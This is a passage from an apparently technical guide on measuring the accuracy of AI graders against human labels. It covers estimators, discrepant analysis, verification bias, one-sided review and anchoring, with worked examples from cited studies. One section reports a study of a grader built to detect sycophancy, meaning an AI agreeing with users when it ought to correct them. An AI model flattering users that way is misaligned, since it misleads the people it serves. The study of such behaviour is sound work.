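The estimated score is the average contribution over all N answers. Suppose the grader passes an answer, the predicted chance that people would accept it is 0.75, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected for labeling. If people label it and accept it, it contributes 0.75 + 20 × 0.25 = 5.75. If they reject it, it contributes 0.75 − 20 × 0.75 = −14.25. Both values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but over many such answers they average 0.75 if the prediction is right.

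Now suppose the team predicts 0.9, but people accept only 75% of such answers. Unlabelled answers contribute 0.9 each. Labelled ones contribute 2.9 if people accept them and −17.1 if they don't, an average of −2.1. Since one answer in 20 has a label, the overall average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−2.1), which is still 0.75.

Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average in large samples if either the predictions or the selection chances are correct. In a planned validation, the team knows the selection chances, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. With a convenience sample, nobody knows the selection chances, so the estimate depends on the prediction model being right.

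When every answer has the same chance π of selection, Kim's formula for the variance can be written as

Var(θ̂) ≈ (σ²/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − ρ²)].

Here σ² is the variance of the human labels and ρ is the correlation between the predictions and those labels. The first term is the error that would remain if people had labelled all N answers, because those answers are treated as a sample from a wider population. The second term is the error added by labelling only some of them. It is zero if the grader predicts human labels perfectly or if people label everything.

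Most of the other estimators are special cases of this formula. It becomes prediction-powered inference when the prediction is the grader's verdict and every answer is equally likely to be selected, and it becomes the stratified average when the prediction is the same for every answer in a stratum. The only exception is the sensitivity and specificity correction, which divides by an estimate of how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones.

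In Koomullil's study, eight ways of predicting which grants were for research gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After Koomullil corrected each with the same human labels and their weights, the totals agreed to within $0.4 billion. Koomullil fitted each prediction model on some of the labels and applied it to texts outside that group, so that no text's own label helped to predict it.

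### What each method assumes about selection

These methods can give very different answers when the labelled sample doesn't match the population. The table continues the running example, in which the true accuracy is 50% and the grader reports 60%. It gives the average result in a large sample under three ways of choosing what people label, without any sampling weights:

| Method | Random sample | Equal numbers of each verdict | Older set where 75% are correct |
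|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 50% | 43.8% | 75% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 59.5% | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 60% |
| Verdicts as strata, or λ fitted to the labels | 50% | 50% | 66% |

All four methods work with a random sample. People often sample equal numbers of each verdict to see enough failures, but this biases the sensitivity and specificity correction. The sample then contains too many answers that the grader failed, including correct ones it failed wrongly, so the apparent sensitivity drops from 90% to 85.7%. The apparent specificity rises from 70% to 77.8% for the same reason. With both errors, the correction barely changes the score.

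Sampling weights solve this problem for every method in the table. The grader passed 60% of the answers and failed 40%, so a label on a passed answer should count one and a half times as much as a label on a failed one. The sensitivity then returns to 90% and the specificity to 70%. Weighting also works for a sample that favours disputed answers.

Weights based on the sampling design can't solve the problem in the last column, because the team didn't sample the older labelled answers from the set it now wants to score. Only the sensitivity and specificity correction can still work, and only if the grader's error rates are the same on both sets. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes its method as unbiased whatever mistakes the grader makes, provided the labelled and unlabelled queries come from the same distribution.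 A search engine whose users start asking different questions would gradually break that condition.

Every answer also needs a chance of selection that is not too close to zero. Koomullil tested a design that favoured texts with large sums of money and uncertain predictions. When some texts were very unlikely to be chosen, the 95% intervals contained the true total less than 95% of the time. Setting a minimum chance for every text improved the intervals. If an answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection because the grader is confident about it, people will probably never see it. If they do see it and the grader is wrong, that one label counts a thousand times. Setting a minimum chance means that people label some answers about which the grader seems certain.

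## How checking disagreements can bias the estimated accuracy

Sampling weights can correct for labelling some kinds of answers more often than others, but only if people labelled some of every kind. A team that checks only disagreements has no labels for the answers on which the two scorers agree, and may assume without checking that those scores are right.

### Counting agreements as right

Suppose a grader and a second scorer mark the same 1,000 answers and disagree on 200. People label those 200 and side with the grader on 140. If the team counts all 800 agreements as right, it estimates the grader's accuracy at 940/1,000, or 94%. But if both scorers are wrong on 40 of the 800, the grader's true accuracy is 900/1,000, or 90%.

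Checking only the disagreements inflates each scorer's estimated accuracy by the share of all items on which both are wrong, here 40 in 1,000, so the estimate is never too low. The inflation is the same for both scorers, so the eight-point gap between their estimates is still correct.

The remedy is to add control items. If 60 of them contain three errors, the estimated error rate in the agreement stratum is 5% and the accuracy estimate drops to 90%. The 95% Wilson interval for that error rate runs from 1.7% to 13.7%, which puts the grader's accuracy between 83% and 93%. This range is wide but excludes 94%. On IndiaFinBench, the same shortcut would give Gemini 2.5 Flash an estimated accuracy of 91.4%, while the estimate using Pall's control items is about 77%.

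### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They used it to evaluate tests that detect the genetic material of the chlamydia bacterium, when the established method was to grow the bacterium in a cell culture. Culture misses some infections, so a new test that detects them appears to give false positives. Researchers ran a further test on the specimens that were positive only on the new test, counted the confirmed ones as infections, and recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

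Alula Hadgu argued from 1996 onwards that the practice favours the new test. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, partly defended it. They found that the bias in estimated specificity is small and generally less than the bias from trusting culture alone, but that the bias in estimated sensitivity depends critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

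Suppose culture wrongly calls 1% of 950 uninfected people positive, which is nine or ten people. The new test may correctly call them negative, but nobody rechecks specimens that the new test calls negative, so they count as infections it missed. This lowers its apparent sensitivity. Infections that both tests miss raise its apparent sensitivity, because they are left out of the count of infected people.

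The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which the US regulator wrote for test manufacturers, has an example with 220 people. The new test and an imperfect older test agree on 211 of them and are both wrong on seven. A perfect third test sides with the new test on eight of the nine disagreements. The new test's results look like this:

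| | Compared with the older test | After discrepant analysis | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 88.9% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

The example supports both sides of the argument. Discrepant analysis brings specificity closer to the truth, as Green and colleagues would expect, but it more than doubles the error in sensitivity. The older test also missed six of the seven infections that the new test missed, so discrepant analysis can't find those six.

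In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) similarly conclude, in general terms, that discrepant analysis always gives higher figures than the original comparison, but that either set of figures can be closer to the truth.

The FDA advises against revising the original table. A third test can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so even a coin toss would improve the apparent result. In the grading example, a person who tossed a coin for each of the 200 disputed answers would side with the grader on about 100, and the shortcut would still give an accuracy of 90%.

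The FDA says that researchers can get unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity only if the third test is a proper reference standard and they also apply it to some of the agreements. It suggests, for example, checking every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, which is the stratified design described earlier.

Checking only the disagreements is enough to measure the difference in overall accuracy within the study, although the guidance also says that it can show only which test is right more often, not by how much. The new test alone is right eight times and the older test alone is right once, so the new test leads by 7/220, or 3.2 percentage points, whatever happened on the agreements. The guidance is correct about sensitivity. Among infected people, the new test has four more correct results than the older one, but converting that to a percentage requires the number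 of infected people. The true number is 51, which gives a lead of 7.8 points, but discrepant analysis counts only 46, which gives 8.7.

### Two medical studies from October 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether to revise their results after such checks. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026) evaluated a test that looks for 16 pathogens in spinal fluid. The test found 222 of the 260 pathogens that the comparison tests had found, or 85.4%. The team investigated the 38 misses and the 24 cases in which only the new test was positive. Further testing did not confirm the pathogen in 27 of the misses, but did confirm it in one of the extra positives. Revising the results accordingly raised the figure to 223 of 234, or 95.3%, which the team cited as support for the test's reliability.

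A separate test from the patient's routine care had also found the pathogen in five of the 27 misses that the team removed. Counting those five as misses again would lower the revised figure to 93.3%.

The agreements matter more. The tests agreed on 25,712 negative results, each for one pathogen in one specimen, and the team did not investigate them. If one in 1,000 of these was an infection that both tests missed, the new test would have missed about 26 more infections, and its detection rate would fall back to 86%.

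Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, also retested the specimens on which their two tests disagreed, but did not change the main results. A third test agreed with the new test in 55 of 86 cases. They reported this split without saying which test was right, because the third test was used only on disputed specimens and had its own detection limits.

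Reclassifying would have made a large difference for rhinovirus and enterovirus, which the panel reports as one result. The new test found 172 of the comparison test's 188 positives, or 91.5%. The third test was positive for only three of the 16 cases the new test missed, and for two of the five that only the new test had found. Discrepant analysis would therefore have raised the figure to 174 of 177, or 98.3%.

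Both papers publish the unrevised figures, so readers can see how much the revision changes them or would change them. Tai and colleagues' approach is the better one for a team comparing graders. The team can publish the original table and report how people's judgments on the disputed items split, without using that split to calculate a new accuracy figure.

### Graders that share errors

How much the shortcut inflates accuracy depends on how often the scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose two graders are each wrong on a share e of the answers, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. They are both wrong on a share

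e² + ρe(1 − e).

For two graders that are each 90% accurate, the results are:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Disagree | 18% | 9% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

The correlated graders agree on 91% of answers, compared with 82% for the independent graders, but their agreements are five times as likely to be wrong. If each grader is right in half of its pair's disagreements, counting every agreement as correct gives an estimated accuracy of 91% for the independent graders and 95.5% for the correlated ones. A team that chose between the pairs by agreement rate would pick the correlated graders, whose agreements are less reliable.

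A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tasks. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three sets of questions about what follows from a short text. Based on when the models were wrong, their 32 votes were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. Survey statisticians usually calculate how many independent votes k correlated votes are worth as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. By that formula, 32 votes worth two independent ones have an average correlation of about 0.48. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.1 independent votes.

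Kohli's nine models also gave about as much information as two independent votes on questions of this kind, so a much larger panel seems to add very little. People often disagree about these questions too, and errors may be less correlated when a grader has a clear reference answer.

One partial remedy is to choose a second grader that makes different mistakes, even if it is less accurate. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels' majority votes became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. That gain is too small to make control items unnecessary.

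### Samples balanced by verdict

Labelling equal numbers of passes and fails distorts sensitivity and specificity unless the team weights the labels, as the previous section showed. It also distorts accuracy and κ, and the distortion is much larger when the grader gives one verdict far more often than the other.

Suppose a grader passes 900 of 1,000 answers and fails 100. People would confirm 95% of the passes and 80% of the fails. The team labels 100 passes and all 100 fails, then calculates the usual measures without weights. The table compares them with the true values and with a more lopsided sample of 20 passes and 100 fails:

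| | 100 passes, 100 fails | 20 passes, 100 fails | All 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 82.5% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 82.6% | 48.7% | 97.7% |
| Specificity | 94.1% | 98.8% | 64.0% |
| κ | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The grader rarely fails a good answer but passes more than a third of the bad ones. In the balanced sample, it appears to fail good answers more often than it passes bad ones. The grader passed 900 answers, 45 of them bad, so a sample of 100 passes contains only about five of those bad answers. The sample also includes all 80 bad answers that the grader failed.

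Whether the estimated accuracy is too low or too high depends on which verdict is more reliable. Here the fails are less reliable and the sample has too many of them, so the estimate is too low. If the rare verdict were more reliable, the estimate would be too high.

κ moves the other way from accuracy. In a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, chance agreement is exactly one half whatever labels people give, so κ is simply twice the accuracy minus one. It rises from its true value of 0.68 to 0.75 even though accuracy falls by six points. A κ from a balanced sample is therefore not comparable with one from a random sample.

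Balancing the sample does not bias the rates at which people confirm the grader's passes (95%) and fails (80%). A team that balances its sample should publish both rates, along with the number of passes and fails in the whole set, so that readers can calculate the other figures, such as overall accuracy.

### Verification bias and its correction

The lopsided sample in the table shows what medical researchers call verification bias. It can arise when researchers evaluate a test using only the patients whose condition a definitive test has confirmed (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*). The definitive test may be expensive or invasive, and doctors are more likely to order it for patients who have already tested positive. Developers do something similar when they read the answers their grader failed but only glance at the ones it passed.

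Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It uses the labelled answers only to estimate how often each verdict is right, and takes the number of each verdict from the full set. Let v be the share of all answers that the grader passes, a the share of labelled passes that people accept, and b the share of labelled fails that people accept. Then

sensitivity = va / [va + (1 − v)b]

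specificity = (1 − v)(1 − b) / [(1 − v)(1 − b) + v(1 − a)].

In the example, v is 0.9, a is 0.95 and b is 0.2. Sensitivity is 0.855/0.875, or 97.7%, and specificity is 0.08/0.125, or 64.0%. Weighting each labelled pass by 9 and each labelled fail by 1 gives the same results.

The corrected specificity is unbiased in large samples but not very precise, because it depends on the five bad answers found among 100 passes. With three bad answers, the estimate would be 74.8%, and with seven it would be 55.9%. Only labelling more passes would narrow that range, since people have already labelled every fail.

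The correction assumes that, among answers with the same verdict, the chance of getting a human label doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Random selection within each verdict guarantees this. But suppose people label only 40 of the 100 fails, including all 20 wrong ones because users complained about them. Then b appears to be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the "corrected" specificity is 52.6%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 48 methods for correcting verification bias. Some allow for this kind of selection, but these rely on assumptions that can't be tested with the labels alone.

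With two scorers, the same correction applies to each combination of verdicts. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of 3,000 people, in which a perfect test checks 200 from each of the four combinations of results:

| New test | Older test | People | Infected, out of 200 checked | Estimated infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
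| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test is positive for 1,950 of the estimated 2,040 infected people, so its sensitivity is 95.6%. Comparing it only with the older test gives 90%. Pooling the 800 checks without weights gives 81.8%, and counting agreements as right gives 98.6%. The same data can therefore make the new test look much worse or somewhat better than it is.

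### A κ of 0.82 from a balanced sample

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cheaper models can turn written instructions for a customer service centre into working software rules. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results. To check the grader, two authors labelled 50 outputs it had passed and 50 it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the grader on 91% of the outputs, and the paper reports a κ of 0.82.

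The κ adds no information here, because it is just 2 × 0.91 − 1. The 91% is also not an estimate for all the outputs, since the grader passed about 77% of them. The paper doesn't say how many of the nine disagreements were passes and how many were fails, and the answer matters a good deal:

| | All nine were wrong fails | All nine were wrong passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted accuracy | 96% | 86% |
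| Weighted κ | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Specificity | 100% | 63% |
| Share of outputs people would accept | 81% | 63% |

The true split is probably somewhere between these extremes, and the range doesn't include sampling error. Weighting by verdict alone wouldn't be quite enough, because outputs written by Claude Opus 4.6 make up 40% of the sample but only a quarter of the full set. Exact weights would also need the counts for each model.

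Iyer and colleagues balanced the verdicts so that the more common one wouldn't dominate κ. Balancing also gave them more fails to check, since a random sample of 100 would have contained only about 23. The design was reasonable, but readers could have removed most of the bias if the paper had reported the number of disagreements for each verdict.

### Reviewing only one kind of error

Teams often review fails but not passes, because a wrongly failed answer is easy to notice and annoys the people who built the system. This can only raise the score, since wrongly passed answers are never corrected.

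In the example with 900 passes, the grader's score is 90%, while people would accept 87.5% of the answers. If people review only the fails, they change the 20 good answers among them to passes, and the score rises to 92%. Every correction is right, but the score is now 4.5 points too high instead of 2.5. If they review only the passes, they change the 45 bad answers among them to fails, and the score falls to 85.5%, which is 2 points too low.

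One-sided review can also reorder a leaderboard. Pall scored the same answers to IndiaFinBench by three rules. The first uses string matching. The second uses the verdicts of phi4-mini, the small grader from the earlier adjudication. The third accepts an answer if either method does, so phi4-mini can rescue an answer but can't reject one. A fourth task with yes-or-no answers uses string matching throughout. Four of the twelve models scored as follows:

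| Model | String matching | phi4-mini | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (10th) | 96.6% (joint 8th) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.7% (11th) | 98.0% (joint 1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) | 96.6% (joint 8th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (joint 7th) | 98.0% (joint 1st) |

(These places count every model with a higher score, so some differ from the paper's, which don't skip a place after a tie.)

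DeepSeek-R1-Distill is last under string matching but ties for first under the third rule. It had 99 rejected answers that phi4-mini could rescue, and phi4-mini rescued 93 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 35, and phi4-mini rescued 28. DeepSeek went from 59 answers behind Gemini to six ahead, largely because it had more rejected answers to rescue.

The third rule leaves out the 23 DeepSeek answers that string matching accepted and phi4-mini rejected. Taking those into account moves DeepSeek down to joint seventh. LLaMA-3.3-70B has 38 such answers and drops from joint first to second from last.

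The scores imply that, across all twelve models, phi4-mini accepted 817 answers that string matching had rejected and rejected 236 that it had accepted. The third rule therefore raises the average score by 16.8 points, while using all of phi4-mini's verdicts raises it by 11.9. The third rule also narrows the gap between the best and worst models from 14.5 points to 3.9. Pall includes this rule to show the effect of one-sided review and doesn't present it as the right way to score the benchmark.

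When a lenient reviewer sees only rejected answers, nearly all of its mistakes raise a model's score. Some of the rescues were mistakes. Pall adjudicated ten disputed DeepSeek answers that phi4-mini had accepted, and rejected seven of them. Removing those seven passes, without correcting any other model's score, would move DeepSeek from joint first to joint ninth. The other grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also erred towards leniency. All three errors found in its early audit were wrong final answers that it had accepted after sound working. In one case, the model had answered 19,000 crore rupees and the reference answer was 33,000 crore.

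To avoid the bias, a team can give the reviewer accepted and rejected answers in one shuffled list. If it has already reviewed only one group, it can review a random sample of the other to estimate how many marks would change. For IndiaFinBench, the place to start is the 236 accepted answers that phi4-mini rejected, because the human adjudication included none of them. Reviewing them would show whether LLaMA-3.3-70B really had 38 wrong answers accepted or phi4-mini was too strict in grading its answers.

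### Strata chosen after seeing the labels

A team can also bias its estimates by deciding how to group the answers after people have labelled them. Suppose a grader is 88% accurate on each of ten topics, and people label ten answers per topic. The grader has a 96% chance of making no errors on the labelled answers for at least one topic, while the lowest measured accuracy for any topic will average about 71%. The team might conclude that the grader is perfect on one topic and unreliable on another, although the difference is due to chance.

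If the team keeps all ten topics and weights them by size, the overall estimate is still sound. The bias comes from publishing only the best topic or leaving out the worst one. To test whether a topic really is weak, the team needs new labels, because it picked that topic based on the old ones.

Removing ambiguous answers can have a similar effect. Suppose the grader matches 88 of 100 human labels, and the team rereads the 12 mismatches and discards six as ambiguous. Accuracy rises from 88% to 88/94, or 93.6%. Some of the 88 matches may be just as ambiguous, but nobody reread them. It is fairer to mark ambiguous answers before anyone compares the labels with the grader's verdicts.

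Writing the plan down in advance helps only if it is specific enough. Pall had committed to treating DeepSeek's rise from last to first as a central finding only if phi4-mini supported it, but the plan didn't say whether phi4-mini's verdicts would count in both directions. DeepSeek rises to first place if they count in one direction but not if they count in both, so Pall reported both results.

A team can also move a model several places in the ranking, without changing any of its answers, by trying several versions of the marking instructions and choosing one by its results. Pall's graders accepted numbers within 1% of the reference. With phi4-mini's verdicts counting in both directions, DeepSeek is joint seventh at that tolerance but joint second if numbers must match exactly. LLaMA-3.3-70B scores 94.3% under the exact-match rule and 88.7% under the 1% rule. A looser rule should never lower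 a score, so the change in wording must have affected phi4-mini's verdicts in some other way.

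## When human labels on disputed items are unreliable

The calculations so far treat human labels as correct. That assumption is weakest for the disputed items in a targeted check, because people also tend to disagree on items that graders disagree on. A team that moves its budget from random items to disputed ones may be paying for labels on the items people get wrong most often.

### Items that divide graders also divide people

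*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared human and model labels across 14 studies. It measured model disagreement as the chance that two randomly drawn model labels for a text differ. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, this chance was 0.075 for texts on which people agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. The other seven studies gave almost the same result (0.085 and 0.239). If people disagree on one text in five, then by the first pair of figures those texts make up about 45% of the disagreements between two models, compared with 20% of a random sample.

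People label disputed items less accurately than others, but the grader may be even less accurate on them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and compared both with labels from more careful raters. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and on 280 sentences no more than 62% of its verdicts agreed. On those 280, the crowd's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, down from 80.6% overall, while the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

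On the remaining 1,638 sentences, the published figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and the crowd about 82%. The crowd was more accurate than the AI only where the AI was unsure. A random sample labelled by this crowd would therefore also have been misleading, because many of the AI's apparent errors would have been the crowd's mistakes.

On some tasks, human error is a minor problem. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two graders with nine people whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so human inconsistency can't explain much of their gap with the graders. But that figure covers easy and hard responses together, and a team doing a targeted check needs to know how well people agree on the disputed ones.

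### How random errors shrink a lead

Suppose two graders disagree on some items, and the first is right on a share p of them. People mislabel a share e of the items at random, whichever grader is right. They will then side with the first grader on a share

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If the first grader is right on a fraction p of the disputed items, and people mislabel a fraction e of the items whichever grader is right, the first grader's measured win rate is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The first term covers items that both the first grader and people get right, and the second covers items that both get wrong. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.15, the measured win rate is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71. With e = 0.5, it is 0.5 for any p.

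Random errors in the human labels pull the win rate on disputed items towards one half but not past it. If a fraction e of those labels is wrong, the better grader's lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 15% of labels wrong, a true accuracy gap of 12 points appears as 8.4, and the better grader still comes out ahead on average.

A team can recover p by inverting the formula:

p = (measured win rate − e) / (1 − 2e).

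The correction requires that people's error rate is known, is below one half, and is the same whichever grader is right. With more than two possible marks, the team also needs to know which wrong marks people give. The correction also increases sampling error. With 200 labels, the standard error of p would be 2.8 points if people made no mistakes, but it is 4.6 points after correcting for a 15% error rate. Reducing it to 2.8 points would take about 2.6 times as many labels.

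Two independent labellers can supply an estimate of e. If each has the same error rate, they agree on a share A = 1 − 2e(1 − e) of items, so

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The two acquaintances who re-marked part of IndiaFinBench agreed on 82.3% of the disputed answers, which implies an error rate of about 10% each. If they tend to make the same mistakes, this estimate is too low.

Very low agreement between people also undermines the alternative annotator test, because the test allows the model a larger margin when people disagree more. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass their version of the test once the agreement score fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when the score is at least 0.2, which is a reason not to run it on the disagreement stratum alone.

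Label errors that favour one grader distort the comparison more than random ones. Suppose two graders are each right on half of the disputed items, but people mislabel 5% of the items the first grader gets right and 25% of the items the second gets right. The first grader will appear to be right on 60% of the disputed items, and collecting more labels will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. This could easily happen, since a labeller who is too generous will tend to side with the more generous grader.

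### A sycophancy grader that erred in one direction

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader to detect sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. Three of them labelled 299 responses without seeing the grader's marks, then discussed the cases where they disagreed and finalised their individual labels.

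The grader matched the majority on 93.3% of the responses where the three final labels were unanimous and 78.6% of those where they split two to one. All 24 mismatches were responses that the grader called sycophantic and the majority did not. The published totals are enough to work out the full breakdown for the 297 responses with three definite labels:

| Final human labels | Responses | Grader said sycophantic | Grader matched the majority |
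|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Two yes, one no | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One yes, two no | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Three no | 160 | 18 | 142 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the mismatches are concentrated on ambiguous responses. The mismatch rate is three times as high on those responses, but 18 of the 24 mismatches are on responses that all three people had cleared. The grader's 78.6% agreement with the majority on split responses also combines two very different results. It matched every yes majority but only two of the eight no majorities.

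All 24 mismatches fell on responses the grader had flagged. If people had mislabelled responses at random, the chance of this would be less than one in a million. A better explanation, which the paper also suggests, is that the grader uses a broader definition of sycophancy than people do. Even if every response on which people split counted as sycophantic, people would have found sycophancy in 46% of the 297 responses, compared with the grader's 52%.

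The formula for random errors therefore doesn't help here. A team also couldn't estimate e from these labels, because the three authors had discussed their differences first. The paper warns that their 93.7% agreement doesn't measure independent reliability.

### When the human label is the mistake

A mismatch between a grader and a person can also mean that the person was wrong. If a grader has accuracy a, people have error rate e, and their mistakes are independent, people are responsible for a share

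ae / [ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)]

of the mismatches on a task with two marks. With a 95% accurate grader and 95% accurate people, that is exactly half. The better the grader becomes, the more of its apparent errors are really human ones.

Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, found many such cases. They used a well-known dataset in which crowd workers had labelled sentences on controversial topics as arguments for a position, arguments against it, or neither. On 200 sentences about the minimum wage, o3-mini's labels differed from the crowd's on 35 and GPT-4o's on 31. Some sentences were on both lists, leaving 46 to review:

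| | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent model errors | 35 | 31 |
| Model right, annotators wrong | 10 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy against the original labels | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy after the review | 87.5% | 91% |

For each model, the original label was wrong in 14 of the apparent errors, or at least 40% of them. Pietroń and colleagues still call it premature to accept the higher accuracy figures, because nobody had reviewed the sentences on which the models and annotators agreed. They suspect that shared mistakes are rare, but say this suspicion isn't enough to support a definite number.

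They are right about the accuracy figures, which come from a form of discrepant analysis. The gap between the models, which grew from 2 points to 3.5 in GPT-4o's favour after the review, is more reliable. Both models gave the same label on the other 154 sentences, so any errors in the human labels there affect both scores equally and leave the gap unchanged.

The reviewers knew that a model had disagreed with the annotators on every sentence they read, which may have made them more inclined to find fault with the original labels. A blind review that included some of the 154 would have tested this.

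### When more than one mark is defensible

Sometimes two marks differ and neither is a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one mark. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Most validation studies still make the rater choose one mark.

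When both marks on a disputed item are defensible, forcing people to choose one can determine which grader agrees with the human labels more often. Suppose a lenient grader marks 200 answers "correct" and a strict one marks them all "incorrect". Only one mark is defensible on 120 of them, and the lenient grader is right on 80 of those. Both marks are defensible on the remaining 80. If people label these "incorrect", the strict grader agrees with the human labels on 120 answers and the lenient one on 80. If people label them "correct", the lenient grader agrees on 160 and the strict one on 40.

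Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how many raters found both marks reasonable, unless raters were told what to do in that case. If 60% of raters say a comment isn't toxic, the data would be the same whether all 60% are sure, or 20% are sure and 40% could have gone either way. The difference matters to someone building a filter that should remove anything that could reasonably be read as toxic.

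The experiments used 11 rating tasks and eight language models as graders. They ranked the graders by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well each measure's top-ranked grader filtered content or estimated how common some property was. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with people's forced choices. But its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of eight by that measure.

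The 30% loss is the largest reported, and it depends on an assumption. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model which other marks those people would have accepted, and they repeated the analysis for a range of assumed values. On some tasks, the usual measures still picked the best grader. The graders did answer in both formats, and they varied widely. On one task, the estimated chance that a grader would also accept "fluent" after choosing "not fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. These graders are old models, but a newer one wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the human labels.

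### Showing people the verdict

Labellers who can see the grader's verdict, as the experts who checked *RobustMAD* could, are also prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This bias is worse on disputed items because either mark can look plausible when an item is hard.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used this kind of review in *LLMpedia*. They had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, and a grader marked claims from the articles as supported, refuted or not settled by the evidence. An expert saw each claim with the evidence and the grader's verdict, said whether the verdict was right, and gave a different one if it wasn't. The paper reports 87.9% agreement on 99 claims checked against Wikipedia and 84.4% on 30 checked against other websites. Nobody labelled the claims blind, so we can't tell how much of this agreement comes from anchoring.

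*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests language models for bias about countries in conflict, shows that a blind check of disputed items is practical. Two annotators scored 50 pairs of responses without seeing any grader's output. Half of the pairs were drawn at random, and the other half were those on which two graders disagreed most. On a four-point scale, the annotators' scores matched exactly 66% of the time and were within one point of each other 99% of the time.

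Experiments suggest that showing people a model's labels has a large effect on the labels they give. In a preregistered experiment, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) had 410 crowd workers tag themes in excerpts from community discussions. Five people tagged each excerpt, and their majority vote set the final tags. The researchers then scored GPT-4's tags against these by F1, which combines the share of the model's tags that people also gave with the share of people's tags that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when people worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its tags.

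Showing suggestions also makes the labellers look more reliable. Only 8% of GPT-4's tags were applied by all five labellers when they worked without suggestions, compared with 38% when the interface had already highlighted the tags. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliability if the labellers all saw the same verdict. The suggestions didn't save any time, though labellers who saw them had an extra question to answer.

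Expertise doesn't seem to prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. The closest test of a verdict review is *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in conversations. People first labelled responses independently, and their majority label matched the grader's on 79% of responses. They then reviewed the mismatches with the grader's label and reasoning in view, and said whether its label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97%, so people accepted about six in seven of the labels they had originally contradicted. The paper says the 97% isn't an independent measure of agreement.

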